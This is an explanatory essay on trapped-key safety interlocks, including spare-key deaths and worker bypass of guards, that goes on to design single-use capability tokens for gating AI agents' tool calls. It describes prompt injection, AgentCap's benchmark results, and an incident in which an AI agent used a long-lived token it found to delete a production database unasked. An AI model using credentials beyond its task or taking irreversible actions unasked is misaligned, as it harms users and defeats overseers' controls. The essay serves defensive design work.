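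C&C Power's *Maintenance Bypass Breaker Cabinet* (2013) describes a cabinet that enforces an order with three breakers, two locks and one key. The input breaker feeds the UPS and has no lock. The bypass breaker connects the mains straight to the load. The isolation breaker connects the UPS output to the load. Before touching any breaker, the operator switches the UPS to its internal bypass mode, in which it passes the mains through.

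| Step | Key | Bypass breaker | Isolation breaker | Load fed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Bypass breaker, trapped | Locked open | Closed | UPS |
| 1. Switch the UPS to bypass mode | Bypass breaker, trapped | Locked open | Closed | UPS in bypass mode |
| 2. Turn the key in the bypass breaker's lock | Bypass breaker | Open, unlocked | Closed | UPS in bypass mode |
| 3. Close the bypass breaker | Bypass breaker, removable | Closed | Closed | Both routes |
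| 4. Take out the key and open the isolation breaker | Free | Closed | Open | Bypass breaker |
| 5. Put the key in the isolation breaker's lock and turn it | Isolation breaker, trapped | Closed | Locked open | Bypass breaker |

The load has power at every step because both routes are closed before either opens. After step 3, the free key means the bypass breaker is closed. At the end, the key is in the isolation breaker's lock, whose bolt keeps anyone from reconnecting the UPS while technicians work on it. To shut the UPS down fully, they must also open the input breaker and disconnect the batteries, which this key does not control.

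This single key enforces less than the table might suggest. In normal operation, the bolt on the isolation breaker is withdrawn and its key is elsewhere, so anybody can open that breaker too early and cut off the load. Some locks also free the key at the bypass breaker as soon as the bolt withdraws, so a free key doesn't prove that anybody has closed the breaker. Powerware's *MBM Operation With Kirk Key Interlocks*, instructions for a two-key version, tells the operator to retract the bolt, close the bypass breaker and then remove the second key. It warns that the load will lose power if the operator fails to close the breaker. That warning would hardly be necessary if the key could not come out until the breaker was closed.

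Whether a switch releases its key when locked open or when locked closed can reverse what a scheme guarantees. Kirk's scheme book contains two layouts with the same parts: two switches that connect one load to two supplies, and a single key. In the first, a switch releases its key only when locked open, so the supplies are never connected to each other, but every transfer interrupts the load. In the second, a switch releases its key only when locked closed, so it needs the key to open. The two switches can never both be open, so the load never loses its connection, but each transfer briefly connects the supplies to each other.

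Designers can choose other states. One of Kirk's layouts locks a voltage regulator in its neutral position before anyone can close the switch that bypasses it. In another, locking the earthing switch closed releases the key to a capacitor enclosure. The key from C&C Power's cabinet comes free only when the bypass breaker is carrying the load, so a worker who took it as proof of dead equipment would be badly mistaken. Most keys a worker will meet do fit TSASK's description of a trapped key as removable only in a zero-energy state.

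### The key transfer plan

A free key can mean many things, so people need a key transfer plan, a document that gives the meaning of each one. ISO requires a plan for every trapped-key system, and the supplier must include it with the information for use.

On Kirk's drawings, each lock is marked with its key's code, the letters L-O or L-C, and whether the key is in the lock or out of it. An E or a W shows whether the key can be removed when the bolt is extended or when it is withdrawn. Arrows show which way keys move. ISO uses separate symbols for a key trapped in the lock, a key in the lock but removable, and a key that is out.

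The drawing starts from the normal state because the same locks with the keys in other places make a different system. According to Kirk's white paper, somebody must establish that state, all the possible scenarios, and what the interlock is supposed to achieve. An engineer can then check a plan, as in the examples above, by following each key from lock to lock and looking for a route to a forbidden state. A list of the steps in the normal sequence is not enough for this. The weakness in C&C Power's scheme does not appear if everybody follows the instructions, so to find it an engineer has to ask at each row of the table what else the operator could do.

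The plan must also work in reverse. Before the machine with three doors can restart, each worker shuts and locks a door, takes out its key and returns it to the box. When all three door keys are in, the box releases keys A and B, and the operator can unlock and close the isolators. National Grid requires interlocking to work in both directions. In its example, an access gate can open only after an earthing switch has closed, and somebody must secure the gate shut before the switch can open again.

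An exchange works in reverse because the box releases the incoming keys only when the outgoing ones are returned. The operator doesn't have to retrace the steps exactly, since the three door keys can go back in any order. Each lock checks only its own part of the return, so every key can still go back to its place if a worker leaves a spanner in the machine.

### What an exchange box can and cannot express

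An exchange box releases one set of keys only after every key in another set has been inserted. An apartment lock extends this rule by accepting either of two keys. Sentric Safety Group's Y box releases six or more keys in any order, while Castell's *B* box releases up to five in sequence. An exchange box can also release a personnel key for each person entering the guarded area.

A chain of locks can fix the order of the shutdown itself. Kirk's scheme book has two solutions for an isolator that must not move until four breakers are open. In one, each breaker releases its own key and all four keys go into a transfer block, so the operator can lock the breakers open in any order. In the other, which has no block, each breaker's lock needs the key from the breaker before it, so the operator has to lock them open in a set order. The electrical circuit is the same in both, so the fixed order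 is the designer's choice.

An interlock enforces only the conditions built into its locks. For C&C Power's cabinet, switching the UPS to bypass mode is step 1 of the instructions, but the key turns whether or not the operator has done it. *System Operation*, a manual for a similar one-key arrangement, warns that operating the bypass breaker in any other mode could cause fire, severe injury or death. Schneider Electric's *Shut Down Single System from Normal to Maintenance Bypass Operation* gives the steps in the same order, but in its system a solenoid release keeps the bypass breaker locked open until the UPS has gone into bypass, so the operator can't skip the first step.

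Measured quantities need a similar translation, because a box cannot respond to a pressure of two bar or a temperature of 60 degrees. The designer can fit a sensor that feeds a solenoid, or use the position of a part that implies the quantity, such as the drain valve on ISO's mixing machine. The key from that valve shows only that the valve is open. The designer infers that the pressure has gone, which would be wrong if the drain pipe were blocked.

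A lock cannot exercise judgement, but an interlock scheme can be designed to make the operator ask someone first. Kirk offers a supervisory key, which a named supervisor keeps and which must go into a lock along with the ordinary key. In one layout, three supplies can share a spare busbar, but the operator can transfer a load onto it only with the only supervisor's key. Opening the lock proves only that the operator obtained the key. The supervisor may have thought carefully about the transfer or left the key unattended.

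An exchange box also cannot limit how often something happens. The only memory in the system is the position of the keys, and a shutdown and restart returns them all to where they began. No arrangement of the three-door box could allow five entries a day and prevent a sixth. Single-use tokens could easily do this, because each use destroys one. But a destroyed token cannot go back into the box to release the isolator keys, so a software version needs another way to ensure the doors are shut before the machine restarts.

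## Why there must be no spare key

Every scheme in the last section depends on a fixed number of keys, and no lock can check that number. On the switchboard with two supplies and two keys, a third key would let an operator close all three breakers and join the supplies, even with every lock working as designed.

The board may well arrive with that third key. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Interlock Instruction Manual* (2020) explains that each lock comes with a key in every cylinder because installers need the keys to fit the locks. *Key Interlocking in Electrical Power Systems*, a discussion among electrical testers, includes an exam question about a new substation of this type with a key in each of its three locks. The right answer is that somebody must remove one key from the substation for the system to work as designed.

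### Which link breaks

The machine with two isolators, three doors and a key exchange box has more keys to copy. The proof that both isolators are locked open whenever a door is open has five links. A copied door key breaks link 2 (a key in a door is missing from the box), and a copied isolator key breaks link 4 (an isolator key in the box is missing from its isolator).

| Copied key | Broken link | With the machine running, someone can | With door 1 already open, someone can |
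|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 (door 1) | 2 | Open door 1 without switching anything off | Fill the box with door keys, take out keys A and B, and close both isolators |
| Key A (isolator A) | 4 | Switch off only isolator B, put the copy of key A in the box, and open any door | Close isolator A |

The copied door key exposes people at one door to both supplies, while the copied isolator key exposes people at all three doors to supply A only.

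An unused copy breaks only the count guarantee, but using it can break the others too. If someone opens a door on a running machine with the copy of key 1, the order guarantee fails because the door has opened before the isolators. If someone closes an isolator with the copy of key A while the original is in the box, the state guarantee fails because a key is out of its isolator and that isolator is not held open.

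Copying a personnel key breaks the return guarantee. With a copy, a colleague could shut the gate on a worker, insert the copy and restart the machine while the original was still in the worker's pocket. Having too few personnel keys is also dangerous, because if two people share one key, the first to leave may return it while the other is still inside.

### How manufacturers and sites keep keys unique

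The first job is to remove the installation keys. The machine with three doors has ten lock cylinders: two on the isolators, five in the box and three on the doors. With one key per cylinder, the machine arrives with ten keys but needs only five. All five working keys are trapped in normal running, so Kirk tells installers to remove every loose or removable key before anyone operates the equipment, and it accepts no responsibility for extra keys left in a system. According to Sentric Safety Group (2025), Kirk's stainless-steel HD range avoids the problem because those systems come with exactly the number of keys the customer specifies.

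Keys must also be coded so that no two systems on a site share one by accident. If two systems did share a key, each could have the right number of keys and still have a spare in the other system. According to *The New Edition of ISO 14119* (Fortress, 2024), the standard's annex on trapped keys requires coding that guards against unintentional sharing, keys that are not easy to reproduce, and clear markings on locks and keys. Fortress, which makes interlocks, has more than 200,000 different key cuts.

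Even with that many codes, two locks on the same site could match by chance. If a site had 100 separately coded locks and the manufacturer chose every code at random, the chance of at least one match would be about 2.4%. With only 50 codes to choose from, a site with ten locks would have a 62% chance of a match. Manufacturers therefore keep records as well. Fortress has a database of codes and their locations. Kirk Key Interlock Company has records going back to 1945 and asks for the final user's name and location with every order, so that it can avoid giving one site the same code twice.

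The records are useful only if the manufacturer knows where its locks are going. *Captive Key Interlocks* (2018), a safety alert from the building materials company Cemex UK, describes a case in which the manufacturer did not know. A contractor had installed new equipment at a Cemex site with a Fortress interlock bought from a wholesaler. During commissioning, staff noticed a spare key, then found that the new keys also opened other interlocks around the site.

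Cemex found that wholesalers stock only a limited number of lock and key combinations, and that other manufacturers' systems carry a similar risk. The company concluded that the contractor should have ordered directly from the manufacturer. It told its sites to record and compare the serial numbers of their locks and keys, and to give the list to any contractor quoting for more interlocks.

Cemex also bans master keys. ISO defines a master key as one that operates several locks with different codes, so a single master key adds an extra key to every system it fits. Fortress sells one range of locks that can take a master key and another that cannot, and Cemex tells its sites to use only the second.

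Finally, a key should be hard to copy. Kirk's traditional key is nickel silver and works a seven-pin tumbler cylinder, like an ordinary door lock. Anyone with a key-cutting machine and the right blank (an uncut key) could in principle copy one, so it helps if the manufacturer restricts the supply of blanks. Kirk's HD keys have a steel shaft with small pins set into it, and Sentric Safety Group says this design prevents duplication. The company also says that HD keys will not snap or fall through standard floor grating. This helps keep the number of keys fixed, because fewer keys need replacing.

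### Lost keys

The danger in losing a key comes from replacing it. If key 1 falls down a drain while door 1 is locked, the box keeps both isolator keys and the machine stays off. Production has stopped, though, so people want a replacement quickly.

Kirk supplies a replacement key only with a signed release form, a purchase order, and authorization from the final user. It lets a site keep leftover installation keys as spares if authorized staff hold them and operators cannot normally access them. According to its manual, an operator should receive a spare only when the corresponding working key "has been destroyed".

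That rule works for a key that has snapped in a lock, because somebody can hand in the pieces, but a lost key may still exist. If the site issues a spare and a cleaner finds the original a month later, the system has two keys, and the cleaner may hang the old one by the panel. It is safer to replace every cylinder that takes the lost key with one of a different code, so that the old key no longer fits anything. For key 1, that means replacing one cylinder in the box and one on the door. This costs more and takes longer than issuing a new key, so a plant manager with a stopped line has a reason to skip it.

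Other authorities are stricter than Kirk about spares. Schneider Electric's support page *Can you order two keys for a Kirk Key interlock setup* says no, because a second key "defeats the entire purpose". Cemex says that sites should already have destroyed their spares. The stricter rule causes more trouble when a key goes missing, but it is much easier to check because any spare is a fault. Where controlled spares are allowed, an inspector has to work out who is supposed to control each one and whether they really do.

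Even a strict rule against spare keys needs checking. Some time after its alert, Cemex UK held an amnesty and asked all its sites to look again for spare and master keys. One site then found duplicate interlock keys. The company thanked the staff for coming forward but questioned whether sites were acting on its alerts.

### Spare keys as a means of defeat

ISO defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses an interlock, by hand or with readily available objects. As a result, people use the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. According to the final draft of the 2024 standard, these objects include uncontrolled spare and master keys, though a spare in a locked safe might not count as uncontrolled.

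The classification matters because the standard gives designers guidance on minimizing foreseeable defeat, so a designer cannot dismiss a spare key as unforeseeable misconduct. In some ways a spare key is worse than the screws and adhesive tape on the same list. Fooling a sensor with tape takes a little ingenuity and leaves something an inspector can see, whereas a spare key works like the original.

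### The death at CPM Group

On 3 October 2016 a 43-year-old maintenance fitter died at CPM Group's precast concrete plant in Frome, Somerset. He was working on a machine that nobody had isolated when a conveyor started and trapped him.

Enclosures surrounded the dangerous machinery, and trapped keys controlled the gates. *Captive Key duplicate leads to Interlock guard bypass*, by the health and safety consultancy LRB Consulting, explains how the locks worked. An employee put a machine key into the gate's lock, which unlocked the gate and released a safety key, or personnel key. While the safety key was out, the lock held the machine key and the dangerous parts stayed isolated.

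The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, inspected the site after the accident and found a spare key. Prior reports in *Worker crushed by machinery at precast plant* that the HSE told Bath Magistrates' Court the spare let people reach the machinery in that area without turning it off and isolating it. Inspectors also found other spare keys that staff could easily get hold of, and found that people commonly entered dangerous areas while machines were running. According to LRB, staff regularly used the spare keys to do so.

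LRB also states that the fitter himself used a spare key. The findings in Prior's report do not include this, and attribute the lack of isolation to wider failings. The fitter's supervisor had authorized the job and, according to LRB, issued a permit to work, which sets out the precautions for a particular task. The supervisor did not check that anybody had taken those precautions, which included isolating the machine and confirming it was safe. CPM had not implemented procedures to ensure isolation before maintenance. Its staff did not consistently understand or apply the procedures it did have, and nobody supervised isolation adequately.

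CPM admitted breaking Britain's main workplace safety law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *British Manufacturer Fined in Machine Guarding Case*. The court fined it £660,000 and ordered it to pay £14,563.57 in costs. Afterwards the HSE inspector, Leo Diez, said, "There should not be any spare keys to captive key systems."

The permit and the keys were separate protections, and both failed at the same time. The interlock was supposed to work even if nobody checked the permit, but with spare keys in circulation it depended, like the permit, on people choosing to follow the procedure.

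### The death at the paper mill

An interlock can also fail when every key is unique. NIOSH's *Journeyman Electrician Electrocuted when Lockout Attempt Fails* (1989) describes such a case at a US pulp and paper mill in December 1988. NIOSH is the US government's research institute for workplace safety.

The mill was partly shut down, and a 39-year-old electrician who had worked there for 12 years was inspecting an electrostatic precipitator with a coworker. Its transformers were in two identical enclosures, called penthouses, each accessible only through a 24-inch (61 cm) hatch in the roof. The company controlled access with what NIOSH calls a sophisticated captive key system. The electrician had correctly locked out transformers 1, 3 and 5. To get the key to the penthouse, he then had to walk from the eighth floor down to the first and back up.

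He told his coworker that the lock on the hatch was broken, so they could save themselves the trip. The coworker asked twice whether the area was safe, and he said it was. He had mistaken one penthouse for the other. He climbed through the hatch of the one still live, touched a conductor and died.

He knew he was skipping a step, but not that he was at the wrong hatch. He had isolated a set of transformers, so the walk to fetch the key probably looked like a formality. But a key for the isolated penthouse should not have fitted the other hatch, so fetching it would have given him one more chance to notice his mistake. His coworker's questions could not provide the same check, because his answers rested on the same mistaken belief.

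NIOSH recommended periodic safety inspections to make sure all equipment was in working order. If a lock jams shut, somebody will report it because they cannot get in, but a lock that no longer holds a hatch shut is easy to leave unrepaired because it makes everybody's work easier.

### No copies, and no way round

The two deaths correspond to two conditions that every trapped-key system has to meet. There must be no copies of the keys and no way to reach the danger without passing the lock. Failing either condition is enough to let someone in, whether through an unlocked hatch or with a spare key to the gate. Software has to meet both conditions too, since an agent that has the database's own password can delete the database without a token.

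The second condition is harder to check, because it concerns the whole boundary as well as the locks. HSE's *Cement company fined £1 million after father crushed* describes the death of a worker under a 1.6-tonne concrete weight at a cement bagging plant in Gloucestershire in 2021. People had routinely removed a section of the perimeter fence. HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident* (2026) reports that a court fined another company £160,000 in September after a worker suffered life-changing injuries through a hole cut into a running conveyor. Neither account mentions a trapped key, but a key-operated gate would have made no difference at either opening.

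Some ways round the lock have to exist. ISO's 2018 specification has clauses on escape release, which lets a person inside get out, and emergency release, which lets rescuers in. An operator in a hurry could use an emergency release to enter a running machine, so using one should also stop the machine and leave an obvious sign that it has been used.

### Why people go round the lock

People often defeat safeguards. HVBG, the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied how often they did so and why in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, the roughly 1,000 experts consulted estimated that people defeated safeguards, permanently or from time to time, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. A more recent figure, which IBF Solutions attributes to DGUV surveys, is about 27%, with up to 10,000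 accidents a year.

These numbers cover safeguards of every kind, so they do not show how often people defeat trapped keys. The 2006 figure is also an estimate by safety specialists, who may see more tampering than most people or may miss what operators hide from them. The fall from 37% to 27% may therefore not be a real improvement. Even so, designers should expect someone to try to get past a safeguard that gets in the way.

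People defeated guards to make work simpler or faster, according to the 2006 study. The electrician at the paper mill wanted to avoid a long walk. If a production line jams ten times a shift, and each proper entry adds five minutes of walking, key-turning and waiting, following the procedure takes an extra 50 minutes a shift. A worker who follows it may then look slower than a colleague with a spare key. IBF Solutions traces many cases of defeated guards to flaws in the design, or to designers who gave too little thought to how people work.

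Designers can therefore reduce defeat by making the proper route less tedious, as well as by making keys harder to copy. ISO's 2018 specification lists "scheme design for ease of use" under design to minimize defeat. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* describes the organization's web application, which companies can use to assess the incentive to bypass a machine's safeguards and work out how to reduce it.

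If people need to adjust or observe a machine while it moves, a lock that allows entry only when everything is off gives them a reason to bypass it. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) suggests special operating modes for such tasks. The machine might run at a quarter of its normal speed, and only while the worker holds down a control. A trapped-key interlock can govern such a mode by releasing the key to the slow-speed control only once production mode is off.

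A designer can also shorten the wait by replacing a fixed timer with a stopped-motion release, and can often shorten the walk by moving the exchange box. At a mill like the one in the NIOSH case, a solenoid release unit on the eighth floor could free the hatch key when the switches were open, so nobody would have to use the stairs. That key would be weaker evidence that the switches were open than one from a bolt lock on the switch, because it would depend on the wiring. The designer has to weigh that loss against the likelihood that workers will skip a long walk, since a weaker interlock may well protect them better if they would avoid the stronger one.

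## Making a token that works like a key

An interlock for an AI agent needs a permission that the agent can carry from one tool to the next but cannot forge. Computer scientists have had the basic idea since the 1960s. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on its history, credits Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966. They were designing an operating system for computers that run many people's programs at once, and wanted to stop one program from overwriting another's data. In their design, a capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and lists what a program may do with it, such as read it but not change it. The operating system keeps each program's capabilities in a list, and the program refers to one by its position there. A program cannot invent a capability because only the operating system can change the list.

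*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the best-known case for capabilities with a story that Hardy calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and because the compiler could write there, it overwrote the billing records.

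Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer had none for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written to it on the customer's behalf. A capability both identifies the object and authorizes the action, much as a coded key fits only the lock it is meant for.

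An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It takes instructions from its user, but it also reads web pages, emails and files, where an attacker can hide instructions (a trick called prompt injection). If the agent has one password for everything, it uses the same authority whoever gave the instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that software should therefore check authority at each tool call. An agent may hold a valid credential (a password or similar secret) and still lack permission for a particular request.

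People often explain capabilities by comparing them to keys. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the comparison misleads because it usually assumes that anyone with a key can copy it and give the copy to anyone. In most real capability systems, the operating system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to a program it already has access to. But a language model works with text, and a token in that text is as easy to copy as any other word. An agent's token is therefore closer to a copyable key than to a capability in those systems, so it should work only once.

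### What the token contains

A tool can work like the lock on an isolator by finishing its step, checking the result, and issuing a token only if the result is correct. The design needs a ledger, which is a durable record kept outside the agent of which tokens the tools have issued and which the agent has used.

```
When a tool finishes its step:
    inspect the system
    if it is not in the required state, stop and issue nothing
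    create a token containing
        id          a new random number
        issuer      the tool that has just finished
        action      the next tool call that the token permits
        arguments   the exact arguments of that call
        agent       the agent that may make the call
        session     the job that the call belongs to
    sign the token
    enter its id in the ledger as "unused"
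    give the token to the agent

When the agent calls the next tool, the gate must
    check the signature
    compare the token's fields with the call
    change the id in the ledger from "unused" to "used"
    refuse the call if any of these fails
    otherwise run the tool
```

The action and arguments in the token work like the coding on a physical key. If the token contained only the action, an agent that had backed up a test table could use its token to delete the customer records.

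A metal key works for anyone who picks it up, whereas the agent field ties a token to one agent. The field is useful only if the gate can tell which agent is calling. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, suggests checking this with a challenge. The service sends a random string, the agent's software signs it with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the agent's public key. Someone who had stolen only the token would fail this check.

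A signature stops the agent from writing its own token. In the simplest kind, the issuing tool feeds the token's contents and a secret number into a function called an HMAC and attaches the output to the token. If the agent changes the table name, the output no longer matches, and nobody can work out the right one without the secret.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, extended this method so that a holder can narrow a token without going back to the issuer. Their tokens, called macaroons, start with an identifier and its HMAC. To add a restriction such as "read only", the holder computes a new HMAC of the restriction, with the old HMAC as the secret, and passes on only the new one:

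- signature 1 = HMAC(service's secret, identifier)
- signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "read only")

The service has the original secret, so it can repeat both steps and compare the result with signature 2. Anyone can add another restriction in the same way. Removing one would require signature 1, which the recipient never had and cannot work out from signature 2.

Any tool that can check an HMAC can also produce one, because both jobs need the same secret. If a delete tool checked the backup tool's tokens this way, a fault in the delete tool could let it issue a token for a backup that never happened. Public-key signatures avoid this because the backup tool signs with a private key and the delete tool checks with a public key, which can't be used to sign.

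### Signing a token or looking it up

The signature is optional if the gate can reach the ledger. The issuing tool can write all the fields into the ledger and give the agent only the random number, which the gate looks up. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all.

Connect2id's *Implementing OAuth 2.0 access tokens*, a guide to a widely used standard for online permissions, compares random-number tokens with signed tokens. A random number is short, and its issuer can cancel it almost immediately, but the gate must make a network request each time somebody presents it. A signed token contains everything the gate needs to check it, so no request is necessary. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that cancelling a token becomes extremely hard or even impossible when the gate works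 offline. They think the delay of a lookup is acceptable in most cases.

A signature stays valid after a single-use token has been used, so the gate has to check the ledger to find out whether the agent has already used the token. Signing the token therefore saves no network request, and if one organization runs all the tools, a random number looked up in the ledger is probably enough. A signature helps when the tools belong to different organizations, or when too many people can edit the ledger. With lookups alone, anyone who can write to the ledger can create a permission, but if the gate also requires a signature, a forger needs the signing key too.

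Either way, the gate must refuse every call when it cannot reach the ledger. A lost connection then acts like a broken wire on a solenoid release, which delays the work without putting anyone in danger.

### Deleting a database table

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an old database table, `orders_2019`. A careful administrator would pause writes (changes to the table) so that the data stays still, take a backup, restore that backup to a spare database to see whether it works, and only then delete the original. With tokens, the order looks like this:

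| Step | What the tool checks before it issues anything | Tokens used up | Tokens issued | Nearest trapped-key device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause writes | The database refuses a trial write, and no earlier write is still running | None | Backup token, pause token | Isolator lock that releases two keys |
| Back up | The backup file is complete | Backup token | Test token | Lock that holds one key and releases another |
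| Test the restore | The restored copy matches the paused table | Test token | Restore token | Lock that holds one key and releases another |
| Delete the table | Nothing, because no step follows | Pause token, restore token | None | Door that needs two keys |

The agent cannot delete the table first, because it has no tokens, and it cannot skip the restore test, because only that test issues a restore token. If the backup fails, the backup tool issues no token and the sequence stops.

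The deletion needs two tokens because the restore token is evidence only about the backup. The pause token shows that the table had stopped changing when the backup tool copied it. If writes resumed after the backup, new orders would exist only in the original table, and deleting it would lose them. The pause token is therefore useful only if writes stay paused until the deletion, and a string of data cannot keep them paused the way a bolt holds a handle.

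Two tokens can also be valid but come from different pauses. Suppose the agent pauses writes on Monday, backs up the table and passes the restore test, but then lets writes resume. On Thursday it pauses writes again and gets a new pause token. It now holds Monday's restore token and Thursday's pause token, both valid and unused. If the gate accepted the pair and allowed the deletion, the company would lose three days of orders. The session field does not prevent this if both pauses happen in one long session. The fix is to number each pause, copy the number into every token that follows from it, and have the delete gate require the same number on both tokens. Metal keys do not have this problem in the schemes described earlier, because Monday's key would have had to go back into its lock before writes could resume.

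Macaroons, described by Birgisson and colleagues, offer another way to build the step that needs two tokens, because they can carry a restriction that only another service can satisfy. The pause tool could issue a deletion macaroon straight away, on the condition that the restore tester approves the backup. The tester would issue its approval as a second, smaller macaroon, and the agent would present both. Before sending them, the agent's software would bind the approval to the deletion macaroon by hashing the two signatures together, so that whoever receives the approval cannot use it with a different macaroon.

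### Where the real credential lives

A database accepts a password or similar credential, not tokens of this kind, so the delete tool needs that credential to delete the table. The tool must keep it in a process that the agent cannot read, and the agent should have only tokens. The secret used to sign the tokens needs the same protection, because an agent that could read it could issue tokens to itself.

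Subramanian and Sengupta propose a credential wallet for this purpose. The wallet is a separate program that holds the private keys, accepts a fixed set of requests and returns only signed results. The keys never enter the text that the model processes, so a hidden instruction in an email cannot make the model reveal them. They also recommend that the wallet give the same message for every refusal, because an attacker could learn from the differences. This would be a nuisance for the delete gate, where the order of the steps is no secret and an agent that receives only the word "refused" may not find out that it has skipped the restore test.

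The software equivalent of a spare key is any standing credential that the agent can reach, such as a password in a configuration file. A general command line is worse, because the agent can use it to search the disk for passwords, run the database's client program, or write a script that skips the gate. Even a perfect token scheme would then fail to protect the table, just as the broken hatch failed to protect the electrician at the paper mill. Coding agents need a command line for much of their work, so a more practical rule is to run it on a machine that holds no production credentials and has no network route to the production database.

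An accident in April 2026 shows how easily an AI agent can find such a key. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post from the cloud hosting company Railway, confirms that a customer's agent deleted a production database without being asked to. The agent was trying to fix something else when it found a long-lived access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reports that, according to the customer, the token was in an unrelated file.

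Railway's service had found the token valid. On the company's website, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay protects against a stolen or misused credential even when the credential passes every check, but it works only for actions that can be reversed.

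### AgentCap

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a similar system that they built and tested at Virginia Tech. The agent proposes a tool call and states a purpose for it. A policy engine, an ordinary program that follows written rules, then decides whether to issue a token. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool. Suresh and Gao assume that the agent cannot bypass the gateway, so AgentCap depends on the custody rules above and cannot supply them.

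An AgentCap token contains:

- its own identifier, the agent, the session and the declared purpose
- the action and the resource, for example writing to a bank account's transfers
- the time of issue, the time of expiry and the number of calls allowed
- the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token
- the other tokens that the action requires, and the groups of permissions that an agent may not hold together
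- a reference to the record of the decision.

The policy engine signs all this with a public-key signature, while the gateway tracks cancellations and how many calls remain. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. To get it, the agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance.

The list has no field for a call's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Before it issues the token, the engine checks where an argument's value came from. If the recipient's account number appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead, but if it appears only in a document that the agent has read, the engine refuses. After the check, the system relies on the software in between to pass on the same call.

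The database example also needs a check like this. Suppose a hidden instruction causes the agent to pause, back up, test and delete the customer table instead of `orders_2019`. Every step would happen in the right order and every token would be genuine, but the agent would delete the wrong table. To prevent that, the pause tool should accept only a table that the user named.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo with 949 attacks and InjecAgent with 1,054. They ran each with two OpenAI models.

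| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The fall in successful attacks is large, and it comes from the rules outside the model, since the models and the attacks were the same in both conditions. The effect on ordinary tasks is less certain. The benchmarks have only 97 and 51 tasks without attacks, so each fall in completed tasks amounts to between three and seven tasks, and Suresh and Gao ran every condition once. They also wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the tasks. They froze the policies before the tests, but a company's staff will ask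 for things that no policy author has read about, and the gateway will refuse legitimate calls more often.

Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write something, which no gate in front of a tool can stop. Others got through because the policy left an argument unprotected or did not mark a source as untrusted. In those cases the enforcement worked but the policy was incomplete, as with the exchange box whose designer knew about only one supply.

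AgentCap includes a program that looks for such mistakes before anybody uses the policy. It checks every pair of permissions, much as an engineer traces each key on a key transfer plan to look for a route to a forbidden state. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited. An engineer checking a plan only for danger could miss that mistake, but people would soon discover it and might well respond by giving the agent a password.

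Issuing and checking a token typically takes about 0.15 milliseconds in total, so an agent has almost no reason to skip the process, unlike a worker who has to fetch a key from another floor. The slow part for an agent is the step itself, such as an hour-long restore test.

### Whether a token shows that the earlier step succeeded

The benchmarks measure resistance to attackers and provide little evidence about enforcing the order of calls. To enforce order, AgentCap requires an agent to hold an earlier token. This requirement is weaker than it first appears, because the policy engine issues each token before the call, as permission to make it. An agent can therefore hold a token for reading the balance without having read it or received a correct answer.

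With the database, this could cause data loss. Suppose the policy let an agent delete a table only if it held a valid backup token. The agent gets the token and tries to take a backup, but the disk is full and the backup fails. The token is still valid, so the agent now meets the condition for deletion. Limiting the token to one call makes the rule stranger, because the agent then meets the condition only before it takes the backup.

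AgentCap's trust score is an indirect safeguard. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% whenever the engine refuses a request or the surrounding software marks a result as abnormal. If the software marked the failed backup as abnormal, the score would drop to 0.56, and a deletion rule that required 0.8, as the sample rule for payments does, would block the agent. This works only if somebody has decided in advance that a failed backup counts as abnormal. Recovery is also slow. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results in a row to get back to 0.8, even if it took a perfect backup a minute later.

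A simpler design has the backup tool issue the next token itself after the work, as in the database example. The token is then evidence that a check passed. The agent must have no part in that check, because if the tool issued a token whenever the agent reported success, the token would be evidence only of the agent's report.

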